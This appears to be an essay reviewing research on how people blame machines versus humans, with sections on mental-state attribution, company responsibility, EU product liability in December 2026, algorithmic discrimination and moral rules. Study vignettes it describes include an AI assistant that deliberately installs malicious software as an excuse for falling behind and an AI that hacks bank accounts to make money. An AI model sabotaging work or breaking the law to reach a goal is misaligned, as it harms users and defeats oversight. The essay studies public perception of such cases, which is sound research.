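Experiments in which researchers controlled what the machine knew pose a more direct challenge. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked why people blame robots at all, when most philosophers think it makes no sense to. They suspected that people ascribe to robots what lawyers call mens rea, a guilty mind, which includes knowingly taking a risk.

The story is about a farm whose potato fields are managed by Jarvis, who is either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater, and knows about this side effect in half of the versions. Many people fall seriously ill if the season is dry, but nobody does if it is rainy. With three actors, two states of knowledge and two outcomes, there were twelve versions, and each of the 513 American participants read one.

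Knowledge affected the ratings far more than any other factor. Stuart and Kneer measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings associated with that factor after excluding variation explained by the others. For wrongness, it was 0.19 for knowledge and 0.02 for outcome. For blame, it was 0.22 and close to zero. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot did it, and knowledge raised the wrongness ratings by similar amounts for all three.

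Participants blamed the robot slightly less when people fell ill than when nobody did. This does not fit the claim that people judge machines by outcomes, since the robot's ratings should then have depended mainly on whether anyone fell ill. Stuart and Kneer call the result the inverse outcome effect and suggest that, once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the damage. The effect may be due to chance, because only about 43 people read each version and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the risk (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

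The researchers also checked whether participants meant it literally when they said that a robot knew something. Participants could choose more cautious wordings, such as putting "knew" in quotation marks or saying that the robot merely "had information", but they did not favor these for the robot any more than for the human. They also rated the robot's and the human's desire to pollute about equally, with both below the midpoint of the scale.

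In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart changed the robot's abilities instead. All 347 participants read about a robot that was aware of a 20 percent chance of polluting the water. The simplest robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "human health". A more advanced one understood pollution and health and could form ideas about what people were thinking, and the most advanced also had something like emotions. Participants thought the two advanced robots more reckless than the simple one and blamed them more, but the added emotions made no difference. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that agency matters and the ability to feel does not. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant effect on how participants judged the robot, so the inverse outcome effect did not reappear.

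The farm experiments don't refute the first principle outright, because knowing about a side effect is different from intending it and both experiments used essentially one story. But they show that people can judge a machine by its state of mind when the story describes it. Hidalgo's scenarios mostly describe what the machine did and what happened next. Readers can imagine why a politician would try to save a whole town, but they may have no idea why an algorithm would. If so, they judge the algorithm by its outcome partly because they have little other information.

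Evidence on whether people blame AI less than humans is mixed and depends strongly on context, according to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) still lists conflicting findings. Newer experiments add to the evidence that people credit AI with mental states relevant to blame. In one, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 and the user's at 38. But everyone read the same story, so the experiment can't show how much foresight or outcome affected the blame.

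A direct test of the first principle would vary intention and outcome separately for both humans and machines. *Which Matters More* (2025) does this only for humans. It uses four versions of each story, in which a person means no harm and causes none, causes harm by accident, tries to cause harm and fails, or tries and succeeds. The same four versions could feature either a person or a kitchen robot serving soup to a colleague with a peanut allergy. If the first principle is right, people should judge the robot more harshly when it serves her peanuts by accident than when it tries to harm her and fails because she spills the soup. They should judge the person more harshly for the failed attempt.

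## What the findings mean for responsibility, law and government

Hidalgo thinks these differences in judgment matter because they can lead people to reject useful machines or adopt harmful ones. In an interview with City Journal when the book was new, he said that people need to know when to accept algorithms, when to reject them and "when to give them another chance". He complained that reactionary positions dominated much of the online debate. He wanted people to understand how and why they judge humans and machines differently, but he didn't ask them to judge both equally.

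Some of those reasons may be good. Anger at a careless driver may change how one person drives, while anger at a faulty driving program may lead its developer to correct every copy. But the anger has to reach someone who can act on it, and the book has much less evidence about who that should be.

### Blame moves toward the company

Most of that evidence comes from stories about offensive advertisements. A clothing company wants an image that combines rivalry and love, a transport company wants a joke on the word "riding", and a fashion company wants to present fashion as an addiction. Each gives the job to a human marketer or an AI system, and the result shocks some of the public. Participants disliked the human and the AI about equally and judged their work about equally wrong, though they saw more intention in the human.

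The researchers also asked whether the marketeer or the company was more responsible for the images, and which of them should respond to the public. Participants leaned further toward the company when an AI had made the advertisement. Hidalgo and colleagues report the same shift in the stories about the plagiarized lyrics, the obscene comedy sketch and the actors who urinate onstage.

Managers delegate partly to pass on responsibility. They can blame whoever did the work if it goes badly and still take credit if it goes well. Hidalgo and colleagues use these findings to argue that AI removes this protection, which they call a "firewall", and that this could discourage cautious managers from using AI at all.

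Six stories can't support all of that. The question asked people to compare the maker's responsibility with the company's, so answers would move toward the company if people thought a machine can't be responsible for anything, even if they didn't blame the company any more. Bigman's research found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, so a company might get a larger share of a smaller amount of blame. The stories also leave out the manager who chose the AI and the firm that sold it. A manager may find a software supplier as easy to blame as an employee. The participants were members of the public, not managers deciding whether to buy a system.

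The shift itself is plausible, though. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites two other studies in which people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms using them.

### One AI's misconduct can count against others

Manoli and colleagues tested whether people hold one AI's conduct against other AIs. Some American participants read about an office assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts the whole department. Others read about an assistant who downloads ordinary software by the usual procedure. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to do various immoral things.

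| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (experiment 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (experiment 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (experiment 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (experiment 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the ratings covered all AIs and all humans. The damage spread only to AIs. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as largely alike but know how varied humans are.

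"Double standard" is a slightly misleading term for this result. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general, so AIs had a better reputation to lose. The second experiment also introduced the name, the broader groups and the rating of both groups at once, so it can't show which of these changes mattered.

The ratings of the individual saboteurs are closer to Hidalgo's finding that people are often harder on a human when an act looks deliberate. Participants expected more immoral conduct from the human saboteur than from the AI, by 5.30 to 4.53 in the first experiment and 5.58 to 5.17 in the second. Manoli and colleagues write that participants judged the individual chatbot more harshly in the first experiment, but these averages show the opposite.

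If reputations spread like this, the failures of careless developers will hurt careful ones too. Governments could have the same problem. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in welfare programs. An AI's mistake changed people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake changed their opinion of other humans. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would put at least some of the cost on the company responsible.

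### Negligence, recklessness and dogs

The book's last chapter introduces negligence and recklessness, two legal ideas that could determine who pays when a machine causes harm. A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to warn of a foreseeable risk or to take proper care to avoid it, which usually means falling short of industry standards or common sense. It is reckless if it knows about the risk or avoids learning about it. The manufacturer of the autonomous excavator that dug through a grave might be negligent if it never considered graves, and would be reckless if it ignored its own engineers' warnings. Both legal tests depend on what people knew or should have known, even if the public judges the excavator by the damage.

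AI makes risks harder to foresee. A manufacturer is not normally liable to someone who uses an umbrella as a parachute, but the intended uses of a system that learns, or that its owner can reprogram, are harder to define. Hidalgo and colleagues expect some manufacturers to respond by limiting what users can change. They also note that it may be hard to divide liability among the people responsible for the data, the algorithms, the hardware and the programming.

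Another option is vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for harm done by another, as a company does for its drivers. Hidalgo and colleagues extend the idea to dog owners and mention a proposal to treat robots as domestic animals, which have some autonomy but usually no moral responsibilities. This would give a victim someone to claim compensation from without anyone having to decide whether the robot has a mind.

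The comparison with dogs works less well for control, because developers have more control over programs than anyone has over dogs. A developer can often change the behavior of every copy of a program overnight, long after selling it. The book's comparison with cars is better, since manufacturers are responsible for the design and drivers for the driving. When a car has no driver, more of the responsibility should fall on the manufacturer and the company that runs the car.

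### European law in December 2026

Negligence and recklessness both require fault, but the European Union has had no-fault liability rules for defective products since 1985. A victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) extends these rules to software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if people develop and supply it outside any business.

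A product remains under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update, as Januschewsky (2026) explains to Austrian software firms in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. Member states must write them into national law by then, but not all are ready. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

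People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability on their own, although other laws may cover them. AI agents carry out tasks on a user's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

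The no-fault rules therefore cover most of the physical accidents in which Hidalgo's participants were harsher on machines. They don't cover the economic losses in the central bank story or the discrimination in the hiring story. Those victims would need a different law, and might have to prove that someone was at fault.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page says that one of the parliament's committees called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in February 2025 and published the formal notice that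 October, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports. The Commission had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it.

The argument resumed a year later, in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. Kokalari's answer doesn't address the point about victims, because the AI Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI but doesn't set up a system of compensation. Stanciuc adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

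### Discrimination without intent

American law dealt with unintended discrimination long before employers used hiring algorithms. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs, which kept out many Black workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such requirements can violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the employer did not mean to discriminate. Hidalgo and colleagues summarize the ruling as making discriminatory outcomes illegal regardless of intent. This summary is slightly too broad, because an employer may keep a requirement if it can show that the requirement is related to the job.

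The *Griggs* ruling suits algorithms well because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a résumé scanner is prejudiced. Hidalgo and colleagues infer that the people who create an algorithm may be liable for bias they didn't intend, though *Griggs* concerned an employer, not the makers of its tests. They expect a new industry to develop for auditing algorithms and certifying the unbiased ones.

One of their examples is a 2016 audit by journalists at ProPublica, who examined the risk scores that an algorithm had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. They found that the algorithm had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

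An auditor also has to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in group A would repay a loan, but only 20 of every 100 in group B, and that a bank lends only to people who would repay. If it lends to 20 of every 100 people in each group, both groups get loans at the same rate, but it turns away 20 people in group A who would have repaid and none in group B. If it lends to everyone who would repay, group A gets loans at twice the rate of group B. The bank can't satisfy both definitions, so a certificate of fairness means little unless the auditor explains which one it uses.

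Removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem either. The book describes research by Kleinberg and colleagues on college admissions, in which the model that explicitly used race produced the best results for both grades and racial balance. If two students have the same test score but one had far fewer advantages, a model without data on race can't take that into account. American universities could not simply adopt this method, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

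Hidalgo and colleagues also see *Griggs* reflected in their participants' judgments. In the chapter on discrimination, they note that people saw more intention in biased humans than in biased machines but rated the two almost equally wrong, which they take to suggest that people judge unfairness by its outcome rather than by intention. But in the executive summary, they write that differences in intention mostly explain why people judged humans more harshly than machines in these stories.

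Both explanations can be partly right. The unfair outcome may explain why humans and machines both received high wrongness scores, and intention may explain the small gap between them. The moral function also predicts a small gap, because at a harm of 0.8, raising intention by 0.2 adds only about 0.05 to a human's wrongness score. But if both explanations are partly right, people judge intention as well as outcome, and the chapter's conclusion is too strong.

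The stories don't reveal whether the biased manager meant to discriminate, so they can't show whether people's judgments are close to the reasoning in *Griggs*. They would be close if people judged a manager who set out to exclude Black applicants no more harshly than one who used a test in good faith with the same result.

### Moral rules and Gödel's theorem

Auditors and courts mostly deal with harm after a machine has caused it. Developers could instead give machines moral rules in advance, but Hidalgo and colleagues think it naive to expect rules to be enough. They give two examples from fiction. In a story by Isaac Asimov, a mind-reading robot called Herbie may not injure people or let them come to harm, so it tells them whatever they want to hear. The lies eventually hurt them too, and Herbie breaks down when every answer would cause harm. In the 2018 video game *Detroit*, an android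 maid called Kara is supposed to obey her owner and protect his daughter, whom he abuses.

Hidalgo and colleagues note that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that mathematics is incomplete, and they see no reason to think that a system as complex as morality is complete.

Gödel's theorem doesn't support that step. It concerns formal systems, in which a mechanical procedure can check every proof. If such a system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Morality may not be a formal system at all, and a robot's moral rules need not include arithmetic. Complexity doesn't guarantee incompleteness either. Mathematicians have proved that some substantial systems are complete, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. The theorem doesn't prove anything about ethics, but it is a useful analogy for how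 adding rules may not close every gap.

In the stories, Herbie's and Kara's rules give conflicting answers, which is a different problem from an incomplete system leaving some questions unanswered. A designer could help Kara by ranking the child's safety above obedience. Herbie would need some way of comparing harms, since every answer causes some harm. Hidalgo and colleagues make a stronger argument when they observe that rules which work for one person can conflict once several people are involved. This doesn't depend on Gödel, and it is a practical reason to doubt that a short list of rules will be enough.

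### Judging governments by their results

Hidalgo and colleagues end by applying their main idea to governments. People often judge a government by the intentions they attribute to its leader, and the same policy can look honest or suspicious depending on whether they support that leader. They do this even though government bureaucracies follow fixed rules and procedures, which is why the sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracies to machines. People seem to judge companies this way less often. Few judge a car by who runs the company that made it, perhaps because business leaders are less well known and a car's quality is easier to check than a public service's.

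This habit could give an inefficient government with a charismatic leader an advantage over an efficient one with a dull leader. It may also be hard to break. The book describes attributing intentions as a shortcut that lets people learn a lot from a few examples but makes them slow to change their minds. Someone who has decided what a president really wants will tend to interpret each new policy accordingly.

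Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that a more direct or digital democracy might shift attention from leaders' intentions to results. They cite Hidalgo's 2018 TED talk, *A Bold Idea to Replace Politicians*, in which he proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on their behalf, an idea he calls augmented democracy. His group has since tested language models in this role, but accurately predicting someone's vote wouldn't show whether that person would judge a government more by its results.

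The book doesn't test this suggestion in an experiment, and some of the research on machines gives reasons for caution. In Stuart and Kneer's story about polluted groundwater, a company's knowledge affected people's judgments much as a person's did, so removing a visible leader may not stop people from looking for motives. In the tsunami stories, participants gave the algorithm less credit than the politician for saving the whole town, so software that governed well might get little thanks. Hidalgo and colleagues also say the change would help only if people could agree on which results they want and measure them accurately, though much of politics is a dispute about these things.
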